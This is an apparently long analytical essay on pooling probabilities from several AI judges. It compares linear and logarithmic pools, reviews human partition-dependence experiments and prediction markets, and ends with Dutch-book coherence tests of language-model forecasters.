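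In *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, Dietrich and List (2014) call this agenda manipulation, where someone influences the pooled probability of one event by adding or removing others. Pooling event by event prevents this, because the pooled probability of "acceptable" then depends only on the judges' probabilities for "acceptable". Pooling this way also takes less information and computation. Their main argument for it is the democratic one that a group's view on an issue should depend only on its members' views on that issue. That argument is weak for AI judges, because a developer assembles them to get accurate grades, not to represent anyone. The manipulation argument is stronger, and it matters even for an honest developer, who still has to choose which outcomes to list.

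Event-by-event pooling does not, however, stop the judges from changing their own answers when they see 32 kinds of fault.

The logarithmic pool is safer when a question-writer leaves an option out, because it is stable under elimination. If A and B from the worked example must answer without "serious fault", the linear pool's odds of "acceptable" against "minor fault" rise from 2 to about 2.5. In grading, though, splitting seems more dangerous than deletion, because it is easy to notice that "serious fault" is missing, but a list of 32 faults can look thorough.

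### Three experts and three outcomes

Alex Mennen's post *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an argument for invariance that doesn't depend on anyone manipulating the grouping. Three experts consider outcomes X, Y and Z, exactly one of which must happen. The first gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, the second 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, and the third 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. The experts' odds for X are 1:1, 1:3 and 1:3. Averaging their log-odds is the same as taking the geometric mean of these odds, which is about 1:2.1, or 32.5 percent. Y and Z get the same probability, so the total is less than 100 percent. When "X or Y" is treated as a single event, the method gives it 67.5 percent, although the separate figures for X and Y add up to 65. Averaging the probabilities gives each outcome one third, as any coherent rule must if it treats the experts alike and the outcomes alike.

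In the comments, one reader answered that we can rescale the three figures to sum to one, which also gives one third each. Mennen replied that the probability of X then depends on which other outcomes the experts are asked about, because it is 32.5 percent if they judge only X and 33.3 percent if they also judge Y and Z.

One might defend the increase by saying that the experts' disagreement about Y and Z is evidence for X. But the further answers can only raise the pooled figure for X or leave it alone, and evidence doesn't behave like that. For a coherent observer,

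$$\Pr(X\mid\text{answers about }X)=E\bigl[\Pr(X\mid\text{all answers})\,\big|\,\text{answers about }X\bigr].$$

If further answers might raise the observer's probability, they must also have some chance of lowering it, because an observer who knew that the probability could rise but not fall should already have raised it.

This seems to me the best argument against reading a logarithmic pool as a statement of what to believe.

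It shows only that if the figure for X can change as more answers come in, it must be able to rise as well as fall.

### What the extra answers can reveal

In the Nixon example in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, the combined probability reasonably changes when a question is added. The man who wants to know where Nixon lives suspects that many professors are eccentric, so he asks whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial to find out which ones are. The first professor rules this out and gives New Jersey 0.85. The second is certain that Nixon is an extraterrestrial and gives New Jersey 0.90. The man might have weighted them equally and arrived at 0.875 if he hadn't asked the extra question, but their answers to it lead him to ignore the second professor and arrive at 0.85.

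A rule with the marginalization property can't do this, because if the professors give New Jersey 0.85 and 0.90, it must return the same figure whatever they think about extraterrestrials. The paper therefore treats the property as a disadvantage of linear pooling. It credits the statistician Dennis Lindley with the general point that full distributions contain more information than merged ones.

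The logarithmic pool does no better here. One professor or the other assigns zero probability to each of the four outcomes, so every geometric mean is zero and the pool is undefined. If we replace the zeros with equally tiny probabilities, the pool gives even odds that Nixon is an extraterrestrial. A rule can therefore violate the marginalization property and still use the extra information badly.

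The man needs a way to set weights. He can use the extra question to choose them and then apply the same weights to both lists, which gives New Jersey 0.85 each time. A developer could similarly include a plainly false option, such as "the answer is in French" for an answer in English, and drop any judge that finds it likely. But a developer who also picks the options could choose one that discredits an inconveniently strict judge. Setting the weights on separate test cases before grading begins prevents this.

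Lindley also had a more basic objection. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, he argued, as did Genest and Zidek, that a pooled distribution is no single person's belief, so it need not behave like one. This is persuasive if the pool is only a summary, but less so once somebody acts on the figure. Elkin and Pettigrew describe a company board that is liable for an injury if its pooled probability of harm was above some threshold. They argue from this case that the order of pooling and updating shouldn't matter, since liability would otherwise be arbitrary. Liability, or a decision to release a model's output, would be arbitrary in the same way if it depended on how finely someone had divided the other outcomes.

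Pennock and Wellman mention the "supra Bayesian", an alternative they trace to Lindley in which the opinion of a single real or imagined individual stands for the group's. If this individual treats the evaluators' answers as evidence, a long list may lead to a different conclusion from a short one because it brings more information. But once the individual has the detailed answers, they have one probability for "acceptable", and adding up the fault scores can't change it. Lindley's objection therefore justifies differences that come from different information, but not the drop from 0.625 to 0.50 in the worked example, where the recorded answers stay the same.

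One could respond by always pooling on the most detailed list of outcomes. That list is obvious for the roll of a die, but faults in a piece of writing can always be divided further, so the question-writer decides where to stop.

### Learning and independence

Linear pooling also has failings. *Aggregating Learned Probabilistic Beliefs* (2013) lists the usual complaints: updating on new evidence before pooling can give a different result from updating afterwards, and pooling can make events dependent even when every evaluator considers them independent.

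Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, questions whether combining opinions before learning something should give the same result as combining them afterwards. Suppose Alice gives "no outbreak", "mild outbreak" and "severe outbreak" probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, while Bob is certain of a severe outbreak. Both then learn that there is an outbreak. Alice becomes certain that it is mild, Bob remains certain that it is severe, and averaging their new opinions gives mild and severe 0.50 each. Averaging first gives 0.45, 0.05 and 0.50, and updating that average lowers the probability of a mild outbreak to 0.09. The lower figure looks more sensible, because Alice had thought an outbreak unlikely, whereas Bob had been certain of one. Elkin and Pettigrew reach the same conclusion about two racing fans, only one of whom expected yesterday's winner to win.

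Updating before pooling hides the fact that Alice was surprised, much as merging the outcomes in the Nixon case hides a sign that one professor is unreliable. Anyone who rejects the marginalization property because it discards such information should also reject external Bayesianity, which is a main theoretical attraction of the logarithmic pool. Yang suggests requiring only that the order of updating and pooling not matter when all the experts gave the same probability to what they later learned. Linear pools meet this weaker requirement.

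A developer could still exploit the order, which accounted for the difference between 0.67 and 0.72 for "acceptable" when A and B learned that any fault must be minor. This is easier to prevent than exploiting the choice of options, since a developer can show the judges all the evidence before they answer.

A betting example from Elkin and Pettigrew supports the complaint about independence. Bill gives heads a probability of 0.25 and rain 0.70, while Sue gives them 0.60 and 0.40. Both consider the coin and the weather unrelated. Their average probabilities are 0.425 for heads and 0.55 for rain, which multiply to about 0.234, but the average of their probabilities for "heads and rain" is 0.2075. A bookmaker can exploit the gap by buying four bets from them, one on each combination of coin and weather, each paying $1,000 if it wins. The bookmaker pays $947.50 in total and is certain to collect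 $1,000.

However, the pair lose money only because they price two of the bets from the pooled combinations and the other two by multiplying averages. If they used pooled figures for all four, the prices would add up to exactly $1,000. The dependence between the coin and the weather is also reasonable if either Bill or Sue is right about everything and nobody knows which. Rain would then be a sign that Bill is right, and Bill thinks heads is unlikely. That assumption is far-fetched for a coin and the weather, but it may not be for two related qualities of the same essay.

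Elkin and Pettigrew add that logarithmic pools do not always preserve independence either. The logarithmic pool preserves it for these four combinations, but not if "heads and rain" is split into two cases and Bill and Sue divide its probability between those cases in different proportions.

*Aggregating Learned Probabilistic Beliefs* concludes that theorists may have dismissed linear pooling too hastily, and essentially reduces its own problem of combining distributions to a linear pool. To see the appeal, suppose one evaluator found faults in 20 of 100 similar outputs and another found them in 120 of 300 others. Together they found faults in 140 of 400, or 0.35, which is the weighted mean of 0.20 and 0.40 with weights of one quarter and three quarters. The same weights give the combined frequency for every kind of fault, however the kinds are grouped.

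### Accuracy on yes-or-no questions

Elkin and Pettigrew also argue for linear pooling on grounds of accuracy. If a pool is not a weighted mean of the members' distributions, there is always some alternative that every member expects to be more accurate. In the worked example, both A and B expect the linear pool's Brier score to be about 0.023 lower than the logarithmic pool's. However, the members' expectations can all be wrong in the same direction.

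Forecasters who prefer averaging log-odds point to how well it performs instead. One commenter on Mennen's post wrote that averaging log-odds and taking the median both far outperform the mean in the cases they care about. Another reported the same pattern in Metaculus data on single yes-or-no questions and offered a simulation to explain it. Each simulated expert looks at a developing situation at a random moment. Those who look later know more and tend to give more extreme probabilities, and averaging log-odds gives extreme answers more influence. Mennen accepted that there are compelling reasons why averaging log-odds performs better in this model.

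Extreme answers don't always reflect better information. Another commenter imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth who puts it at one in ten. The mean is about one in 100, which would make tickets look like a bargain, while averaging log-odds gives about one in 20 million. But someone else pointed out that the tenth person may have looked up the answer while the other nine guessed, in which case the mean is closer to the truth. We can't tell from the probabilities alone whether the tenth person is better informed.

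Averaging log-odds may also do well simply because it gives a more extreme result than averaging the probabilities when the forecasts are on the same side of one half. For example, 0.60 and 0.95 combine to 0.84 instead of 0.775. If a group of forecasters tends to be too cautious, this alone will improve its score.

Even if one rule clearly scored best on yes-or-no questions, that would not settle which rule to use for three outcomes. A yes-or-no question has no rival outcomes to split or merge, so its score cannot reveal inconsistency between different lists of outcomes. Several rules that differ for three outcomes are also identical for two. With equal weights, all four rules in this table average log-odds on a yes-or-no question. The figures are for A and B's original answers.

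| Rule for three outcomes | Acceptable | Minor fault | Serious fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic pool | 0.625 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Average log-odds for each outcome against the rest, then rescale | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average log-odds at each cut-off on the scale | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Average log-odds for "acceptable" against "faulty", then for the kind of fault | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

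No amount of yes-or-no data can distinguish these rules, because they make identical forecasts on every yes-or-no question. A developer with a threshold of 0.60 could choose the first rule and cite a track record that supports the other three equally well. The commenter who cited the Metaculus data made a similar distinction, suggesting that averaging probabilities is probably better for anyone who wants to add forecasts up into a composite result.

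### Pooling the basic events first

Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, propose a compromise. They doubt that a group's probability for every event should depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. A group judging the probability that "the economy will grow or atmospheric CO2 causes global warming" would be odd to ignore what its members think about each half. Their premise-based approach pools certain basic events in this way, then uses the results to constrain the probabilities of other events. If rain and heat are the basic events, a group could derive the probability of "rain and heat" from their pooled probabilities and an estimate of how they are correlated.

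They defend this partly as a description of good reasoning. People usually judge a compound event by judging its parts, so their opinions about the compound add nothing to their opinions about the parts. Agreement about a compound can also be spurious, since people may agree on it for incompatible reasons.

For a grading panel, the natural basic event is "acceptable". The last rule in the table treats it that way by first calculating the combined probability of "acceptable", 0.50, and then dividing the other 0.50 among the faults. "Acceptable" stays at 0.50 however many faults the developer lists, and the panel can still average log-odds if that method has a good track record.

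The weak point is the choice of basic events. Dietrich and List acknowledge that no purely formal criterion identifies them. They suggest checking whether a simple sentence in a natural language expresses the event, but "the output is acceptable" and "the fault is serious" both pass that test. Suppose the developer starts with "serious fault" instead. Averaging log-odds gives it 0.17. The developer then averages log-odds for "acceptable" against "minor fault" among the remaining cases, which gives "acceptable" 0.77 of the other 0.83, or 0.64 overall. That is higher than the logarithmic pool's figure and clears the threshold.

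Someone therefore has to choose the basic events before the judges answer, and the decision at stake is a better guide to that choice than grammar. If release depends only on whether the output is acceptable, "acceptable" is the basic event and the list of faults can be any length. If each of the three categories leads to a different action, all three are basic. Dietrich and List prove that the pool must then be linear on them, provided that it also preserves any certainty the judges share about them.

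## Experiments with people: stated probabilities follow the list of options

Pooling "acceptable" first protects it from a longer list of faults only if the judges' answers stay the same, but people's answers often change. When people give probabilities for a list of outcomes, they lean towards giving each an equal share, such as one half with two options or one quarter with four. Psychologists call this partition dependence, and researchers have since looked for a similar pattern in language models.

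### Two wordings of one question

Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked people for the probability of the same event in two different wordings, neither of which listed any options. Some people gave the probability that "Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week", which encourages a two-way division, Sunday hottest or not, with an equal share of 1/2. Others gave the probability that "the hottest day of the week will be Sunday", which encourages a seven-way division with an equal share of 1/7.

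The experiments were small. In the first, 94 people answered this question and two similar ones about a lacrosse title and the best-performing stock in the Dow Jones index. With the many-way wording, 49 percent of answers matched the equal share for that division (such as 1/7), versus 19 percent with the two-way wording.

To test whether the many-way wording simply makes any event sound less likely, Fox and Rottenstreich asked 42 people how likely the warmest day was to fall on a weekday, an event with an equal share of 5/7. This time, the many-way wording raised the mean answer from 0.61 to 0.72.

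The lean also appeared when people had relevant information. In another experiment, a company planned to offer jobs to 10 of 100 applicants, and participants read part of a recommendation letter for one of them. Their median probability that she would get an offer was 0.40 with the two-way wording and 0.23 with the many-way wording. In a final experiment, 144 people chose between a sure $10 and a gamble that paid $50 if General Motors beat every other Dow stock that day. The gamble attracted 23 percent of people with the two-way wording and 11 percent with the many-way wording, a difference that was barely significant in a one-sided test.

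### A larger replication

In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated these experiments with 603 Americans recruited online, after registering their plan. Each person answered every question, always with the same type of wording. The effect sizes in the table are differences between the two groups' means, measured in standard deviations. Ding and Feldman estimated the 2003 figures from the published statistics, and could calculate only a single figure for the first three questions combined.

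| Event | Equal share, many-way | Mean, two-way wording | Mean, many-way wording | Effect in 2003 | Effect in replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 1/7 | 31.9% | 26.7% | 0.55 (combined) | 0.25 |
| Michigan wins the lacrosse title | 1/7 | 27.7% | 25.1% | 0.55 (combined) | 0.15 |
| IBM is the best Dow stock | 1/30 | 19.8% | 18.0% | 0.55 (combined) | 0.08 |
| Warmest day is a weekday | 5/7 | 56.8% | 66.9% | 0.87 | 0.48 |
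| Applicant gets a job offer | 1/10 | 59.9% | 47.5% | 0.47 | 0.40 |

All five means moved in the predicted direction, but the stock result could easily have been due to chance, and the lacrosse result was statistically significant on one test but not on another. The gamble showed no effect, with 21 percent of people taking it under the two-way wording and 24 percent under the other.

Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful. They had planned to require support in at least three of the four studies. They reached three by counting the first study as a success because two of its three questions showed the effect, a rule they adopted after seeing the data. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. Either label is defensible, because the weekday and job results are strong evidence that the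 effect exists, but most effects were about half their original size or less.

The effects may be weaker partly because changing the wording often doesn't change how people divide the possibilities. Even with the two-way wording, 34 percent of people gave Sunday a probability within five points of 1/7, while only 19 percent came within five points of 1/2. For the lacrosse question, everyone in the replication was also told that the league had seven teams, which makes 1/7 an obvious answer with either wording.

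Ding and Feldman also asked for the probability that each event would not happen. In nine of the ten combinations of question and wording, the average answers for an event and its negation added up to about 100 percent. The answers were inconsistent only between people who had seen different wordings.

### Lists written by analysts

A written list makes it clearer how to divide the possibilities. Decision analysts, who help organizations make choices under uncertainty, often list the possible outcomes and ask an expert for the probability of each. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, tested this procedure in five studies and found that the answers leaned towards equal probabilities, both for separate events and for ranges of a continuous quantity. They suggest that people start from equal probabilities and then adjust them too little to reflect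 their beliefs.

The lean was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading decision analysts still showed it despite their expertise in probability. Smithson and Segale, in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, also found partition dependence in people who gave a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number.

Fox and Clemen connect their results to older research on fault trees, which are diagrams of the possible causes of a failure. If an analyst removes some branches and leaves their causes under "all other problems", people give that category too little probability. Earlier researchers had proposed that people forget causes they cannot see, are unsure what each category covers, or take the list as a hint about the answer the analyst wants. Fox and Clemen found that these explanations could not fully account for partition dependence.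 In grading, a list of faults may therefore shift a judge's answers even if the judge remembers every fault and understands every category.

### A simple model

Suppose an evaluator believes that an event has probability $p$, and the event is one of $n$ listed options. A simple model of the stated probability $r$ is

$$r=\frac{\lambda}{n}+(1-\lambda)\,p,$$

where $\lambda$ measures the lean towards equal shares. At $\lambda=0$ the evaluator states the belief exactly, and at $\lambda=1$ every option gets the same probability. With $\lambda=0.4$ and $p=0.2$, the stated probability is 0.20 + 0.12 = 0.32 with two options and 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.22 with four. The difference of 0.10 would be the same for any $p$, because the belief contributes equally to both answers.

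We can get a rough value of $\lambda$ from the replication by dividing the change in the mean answer by the change in the equal share. For Sunday, the mean changed by 5.3 points and the equal share by 35.7, which gives 0.15. The same calculation gives 0.31 for the job offer and 0.47 for the weekday question. These are probably underestimates, since many people ignored the division that the wording encouraged. They also differ enough that a $\lambda$ measured on one question may be a poor estimate for another.

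Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each outcome does not avoid the lean, because each answer then leans towards one half. With four outcomes and $\lambda=0.4$, the answers would sum to 4 × 0.20 + 0.60 = 1.40. Suleymanov (2025) notes in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* that experiments have found totals above one when people are not told that their answers must sum to one. Rescaling the four answers to sum to one leaves them closer to equal shares than if the evaluator had seen the four options together. The rescaled answers match those of someone with a $\lambda$ of 0.57 who saw the full list.

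### Naming the parts of an event

Partition dependence is easy to confuse with a finding from support theory, which Tversky and Koehler introduced in 1994. Support theory assumes that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description has some support $s$, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The stated probability of an outcome is its share of the total support:

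$$r(E)=\frac{s(E)}{\sum_j s(E_j)}.$$

The theory also assumes that an event described as a whole has no more support than its parts have in total when described separately. For example, "acceptable" and "faulty" might each have a support of 3, so each gets a probability of 0.50. If "minor fault" and "serious fault" each have a support of 2, listing them separately raises the total probability of a fault to 4/7, or about 0.57.

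Naming the parts of an outcome can change judgments even when there is no list to spread probability over. Suleymanov cites an experiment in which many people would pay more for insurance covering hospitalization for any disease or accident than for insurance covering hospitalization for any reason, although the second policy covers everything in the first. Each policy is a single item, so a tendency to give listed options equal shares cannot explain the difference in price. In the Sunday question, by contrast, the answers differ even though neither wording names the other six days, so naming them cannot be the cause.

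Both theories usually predict that an event's total stated probability will rise when a list splits it into separate options, so a rise alone is not evidence for one theory over the other. A better test is to change the rest of the list and compare two outcomes that stay on it. The ratio of their stated probabilities stays the same in support theory but changes under the simple model. With $\lambda=0.4$, for example, the simple model turns beliefs of 0.60 and 0.30 into stated probabilities of 0.49 and 0.31 on a list of three options, but 0.40 and 0.22 on a list of ten.

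The two explanations can both be true. Suleymanov writes that Fox and Rottenstreich extended support theory by letting the stated probability depend on both the equal share and the support. Some experiments have found the reverse effect, where naming the parts of an event lowers its total stated probability. Neither the simple model nor the original support theory predicts this.

### Averaging keeps the lean

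A linear pool of evaluators with the same $\lambda$ gives

$$\sum_i w_i r_i=\frac{\lambda}{n}+(1-\lambda)\sum_i w_i p_i.$$

The pool averages the beliefs and leaves the term $\lambda/n$ unchanged. Suppose three equally weighted evaluators believe an event has a probability of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, respectively, and each has a $\lambda$ of 0.4. With two options they answer 0.26, 0.32 and 0.38, which average 0.32. With four options they answer 0.16, 0.22 and 0.28, which average 0.22. The difference between the averages is 0.10, as it is for each evaluator, and it would be the same with three hundred such evaluators because averaging reduces only the errors that differ between evaluators. If their values of $\lambda$ differ, the pool's $\lambda$ is the weighted average of those values.

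The marginalization property does not prevent this effect, because it applies only to answers already recorded. Merging the other three options in those answers leaves the event's probability at 0.22, but asking the evaluators again with two options gives 0.32.

When a developer lists more faults, the evaluators' lean lowers the pooled probability of "acceptable", while the logarithmic pool raises it. In the worked example with A and B, splitting "faulty" into two options raised that probability from 0.50 to 0.625. If both evaluators have a $\lambda$ of 0.4, they each give "acceptable" only 0.43 on the longer list, and the logarithmic pool gives it 0.46. They still answer 0.50 on the shorter list, so splitting the faults now lowers the pooled result. With a $\lambda$ of about 0.26, the two effects cancel almost exactly, so a developer who tried both lists would see no change in the pooled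 result and might wrongly conclude that neither the evaluators nor the pool responds to the grouping.

### Markets don't remove it either

Letting evaluators profit from each other's mistakes might work better than simply averaging their judgments. Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013) tested this with prediction markets in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*. In these markets, people trade claims that pay out if a given event happens, and the price of a claim serves as the event's probability.

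In a laboratory experiment, 192 people traded claims on financial, sports and weather outcomes. The researchers divided each range of possible values into four intervals, then merged the two lowest for one group of traders and the two highest for another, so each group traded three claims. A summary of the study in The Journalist's Resource gives the example of the temperature in Münster, Germany. One group priced "20 to 23.9 degrees" at 0.354 and "above 24 degrees" at 0.496, for a total of 0.85. The other group priced "above 20 degrees" at 0.707.

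On average, the separate claims cost 0.267 more than the merged claim for financial outcomes, 0.229 more for sports and 0.149 more for weather. If each market's prices summed to one, the simple model would predict a difference of $\lambda/3$, because the same event makes up two of the three claims in one group and one of the three in the other. The observed differences would then imply a $\lambda$ of about 0.80 for finance, 0.69 for sports and 0.45 for weather. Ding and Feldman suggest that financial judgments may be less prone to partition dependence, since their stock questions showed no clear effect, but in these markets the difference was largest for finance.

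Each group of traders saw only one list, so nobody could buy the merged claim and sell its parts for a sure profit. Someone trading both lists might have closed the gap. Similarly, a panel of AI judges normally sees only one set of options.

The lean towards equal probabilities also appeared outside the laboratory. In a game lasting several weeks, 456 players bet on basketball and soccer results. When the list split an event into parts, the players' own stated probabilities for that event were typically 0.20 higher in basketball and 0.15 higher in soccer. Prices in 153 markets for economic statistics showed the same lean. These markets drew informed traders at major financial institutions, according to Caltech, where Camerer works. Sonnemann's dissertation, *Do individual judgment biases diminish in markets?*, concludes from the laboratory, sports and economic data that partition dependence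 can persist in markets.

Horse racing provides weaker evidence, because nobody assigned the horses to races at random, and small and large races may differ in other ways. Across 6.3 million starts, bettors rated long shots more highly in races with fewer horses, as expected if they leaned towards giving every horse an equal chance. Sonnemann and colleagues accept that another explanation might fit any one of their four datasets, but argue that no alternative explains all four.

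### Recovering the underlying belief

If averaging and trading leave the lean in place, one can try to estimate it and work backwards to the belief. Suleymanov's model does this with a different formula. It assumes that people want to stay close to their beliefs but also to remain noncommittal, which pulls their answers towards equal probabilities. The stated probability is then

$$r_i=\frac{p_i^{\kappa}}{\sum_j p_j^{\kappa}}.$$

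Here $\kappa$ runs in the opposite direction to $\lambda$. People state their beliefs exactly at $\kappa=1$ and give equal shares at $\kappa=0$. This model is a logarithmic pool of the person's belief and the equal-share distribution, whereas the simple model is a linear pool of the same two.

To recover the beliefs, we ask a separate yes-or-no question about each outcome. The stated odds are the believed odds raised to the power $\kappa$, so raising them to the power $1/\kappa$ undoes the lean. We don't know $\kappa$, but we can search for the value that makes the recovered probabilities sum to one, as they must. For example, if someone gives each of three exclusive outcomes a probability of 0.40, the answers sum to 1.20. A $\kappa$ of about 0.58 turns each answer into 1/3. The method requires $\kappa$ to be the same for all the yes-or-no questions.

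Suleymanov applied the model to an earlier experiment in which people gave probabilities for the number of heads in ten coin tosses, with the outcomes grouped in several ways. If people are assumed to have believed the true probabilities, the best single value of $\kappa$ was 0.69 for 308 students at Berkeley and 0.23 for 104 customers at a food court in Pittsburgh. The recovery method gave about 0.70 for the students. Their recovered beliefs were close to the true probabilities but too high for exactly five heads and for extreme results, and other research has found both errors. The recovered beliefs helped the model fit the students' answers to the other lists, provided that $\kappa$ could differ from list to list.

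That condition limits the method. With three options (fewer than five heads, exactly five, more than five), the students gave almost equal probabilities, and the best $\kappa$ was close to zero. With five options (up to three heads, four, five, six, seven or more), the best $\kappa$ was above one, so their answers were more uneven than their beliefs. Correcting those answers with the value of 0.70 from the yes-or-no questions would have made them even more uneven.

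## Experiments with language models: the probability of an event and the sum of its parts

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they might share people's lean towards equal shares. Most experiments have instead tested whether a model's answers to separate questions are coherent. Researchers ask about an event, its parts and its complement in separate sessions, so that the model cannot see its earlier answers.

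A bettor's guaranteed profit can measure the mismatch. Suppose a model gives "faulty" a probability of 0.50 in one session, "minor fault" 0.35 in a second and "serious fault" 0.25 in a third. We can treat each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event occurs. A bettor buys the "faulty" ticket for $0.50 and sells the other two for a total of $0.60. If there is a fault, the bettor collects $1 and pays out $1. If there is none, no ticket pays, so the bettor keeps $0.10 in both cases. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the stated probabilities are incoherent. The test doesn't require knowing which outcome occurred, so it works for events years away and for grades with no agreed right answer.

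### Early tests

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 to judge probabilities for 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. One check compares the probability of "A or B" with the sum of the probabilities of its two exclusive parts, "A" and "B but not A", which should be equal. As with people, the models' answers for the parts added up to more than their answer for the whole. Larger models were more coherent, but none was fully coherent.

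Zhu and Griffiths suggest an explanation from psychology, in which a person imagines $N$ cases and combines them with a mild prior expectation of strength $\beta$. If the underlying probability is $p$, the average answer is

$$\frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,p+\frac{\beta}{N+2\beta}.$$

This is the simple model of the lean towards equal shares, with two options and $\lambda=2\beta/(N+2\beta)$. Each answer includes a fixed amount of $\lambda/2$, so the answers for two parts add up to $\lambda/2$ more than the answer for the whole. Every question was yes-or-no, so these results don't show whether the same models would lean towards one quarter when offered four options.

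Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) extended this kind of test to ten checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They used real forecasting questions, some from prediction platforms and others generated from news articles, and tested forecasters built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's o1 models.

Their measure imagines a market in which a bettor who moves an event's price from $p$ to $p'$ earns $\log(p'/p)$ if the event happens and $\log\frac{1-p'}{1-p}$ if it doesn't. The incoherence score is the largest profit that the bettor can guarantee. If a forecaster gives an event $p$ and its negation $q$, the score is

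$$-2\log\Bigl(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)q}\Bigr).$$

Answers of 0.50 and 0.60 add up to 1.10 instead of 1 and score about 0.01, the threshold Paleka and colleagues use for failing a check. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 are also off by 0.10, but they score 0.057 because errors near 0 and 1 count more in this market.

The table shows the share of checks that o1-mini failed and the correlation across forecasters between the incoherence score and the Brier score. A positive correlation means that less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate. In each cell, the first figure is for platform questions and the second is for news questions.

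| Check | What must hold | o1-mini failures | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "A" and "not A" sum to 1 | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same answer | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, B is at least as likely | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 |
| And-or | "A" plus "B" equals "A or B" plus "A and B" | 65%, 57% | 0.20, 0.02 |
| And | "A and B" lies within the limits set by A and B | 24%, 23% | 0.68, 0.54 |
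| Or | "A or B" lies within the limits set by A and B | 48%, 48% | 0.14, −0.24 |
| But | "A or B" equals "A" plus "B but not A" | 60%, 63% | 0.20, 0.63 |
| Conditional | "A" times "B given A" equals "A and B" | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |
| Double conditional | The same rule for three events | 30%, 54% | 0.78, 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | A equals its average over B and "not B" | 47%, 45% | 0.20, −0.11 |
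| All checks combined | | | 0.62, 0.49 |

The "but" check is the closest to regrouping, since it compares an event with the sum of its parts. o1-mini failed it about 60 percent of the time, though it also failed more than half of the paraphrase checks, where only the wording changes. Because the "but" check uses three answers instead of two, wording has more chances to affect the result, and sensitivity to wording could account for most of the failures.

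The correlations also varied between checks. Results on the conditional probability checks tracked accuracy closely, but the correlation for negation was positive on one set of questions and negative on the other. Paleka and colleagues warn that they tested few forecasters and that better models may simply be both more accurate and more consistent. Correcting a forecaster's answers to pass particular checks did not reliably improve its accuracy.

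### Fourteen questions about one stock

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) ran a much larger test on stock returns, with 365,100 answers from 15 models. They drew 100 stock-days, each a company on a date in late 2025. They gave the models the stock's previous 60 daily returns, but not the company's name, and asked for probabilities for the next day's return.

The researchers measured returns in standard deviations and divided them into four bins: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. These bins give 14 events: the four single bins, the six pairs and the four groups of three. They asked the model about each event in a separate session, much as different users would.

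Any of the 14 answers might conflict with any of the others, so the researchers let a computer find the best set of bets. Let $p_i$ be the model's probability for event $i$, and let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if bin $j$ belongs to event $i$ and 0 otherwise. A bettor stakes $b_i$ on each event, with a negative stake for a bet against it. The stakes may total at most one unit, ignoring signs. The incoherence score is the largest profit that the bettor can guarantee whichever bin the return falls in:

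$$\ell(p)=\max_{\sum_i|b_i|\le 1}\;\min_j\;\sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i).$$

This is a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve quickly and exactly. The same number also measures how far the answers are from being coherent. If $\pi$ is a probability distribution over the four bins, then

$$\ell(p)=\min_{\pi}\;\max_i\;\Bigl|\sum_j M_{ij}\pi_j-p_i\Bigr|.$$

The formula gives the size of the smallest change that would make the answers coherent, where the size of a change is its largest single correction. To see why the two formulas agree, suppose the true distribution were $\pi$. With one unit to stake, the bettor would do best to put it all on the event whose price is furthest from its probability under $\pi$, and the expected profit would equal that gap. The worst distribution for the bettor is the one that makes the largest gap as small as possible. A standard theorem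 lets us swap the order of the two optimizations, so the largest gap under that distribution equals the guaranteed profit.

In one case, a model gave 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1. In a separate session it gave 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1, although the two parts sum to 0.7833. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each part and sells a third of a ticket on the union. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the profit is (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or about 0.011. The nearest coherent forecast moves each answer by 0.011, raising the parts to 0.4111 and 0.3944 and lowering the union to 0.8056.

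Here the model gave the whole event a higher probability than the sum of its parts' probabilities, whereas people usually give the parts a higher total. The score measures the size of this gap but not its direction, so a high score is not evidence that a model errs as people do.

### Large differences in coherence, small ones in accuracy

The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with an average score of 0.002. Its score was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on 6. Rounding can't explain the incoherence, since rounding answers to four decimal places would by itself produce a score of at most 0.00005. Still, an error of 0.002 would rarely change a decision.

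The least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, averaged 0.199, which means that at least one of its 14 answers would typically have to move by about 0.20 to make the set coherent. A forecaster who answered 0.50 every time would score 0.25, because the four single bins must sum to one and so at least one of them would have to fall from 0.50 to 0.25 or lower.

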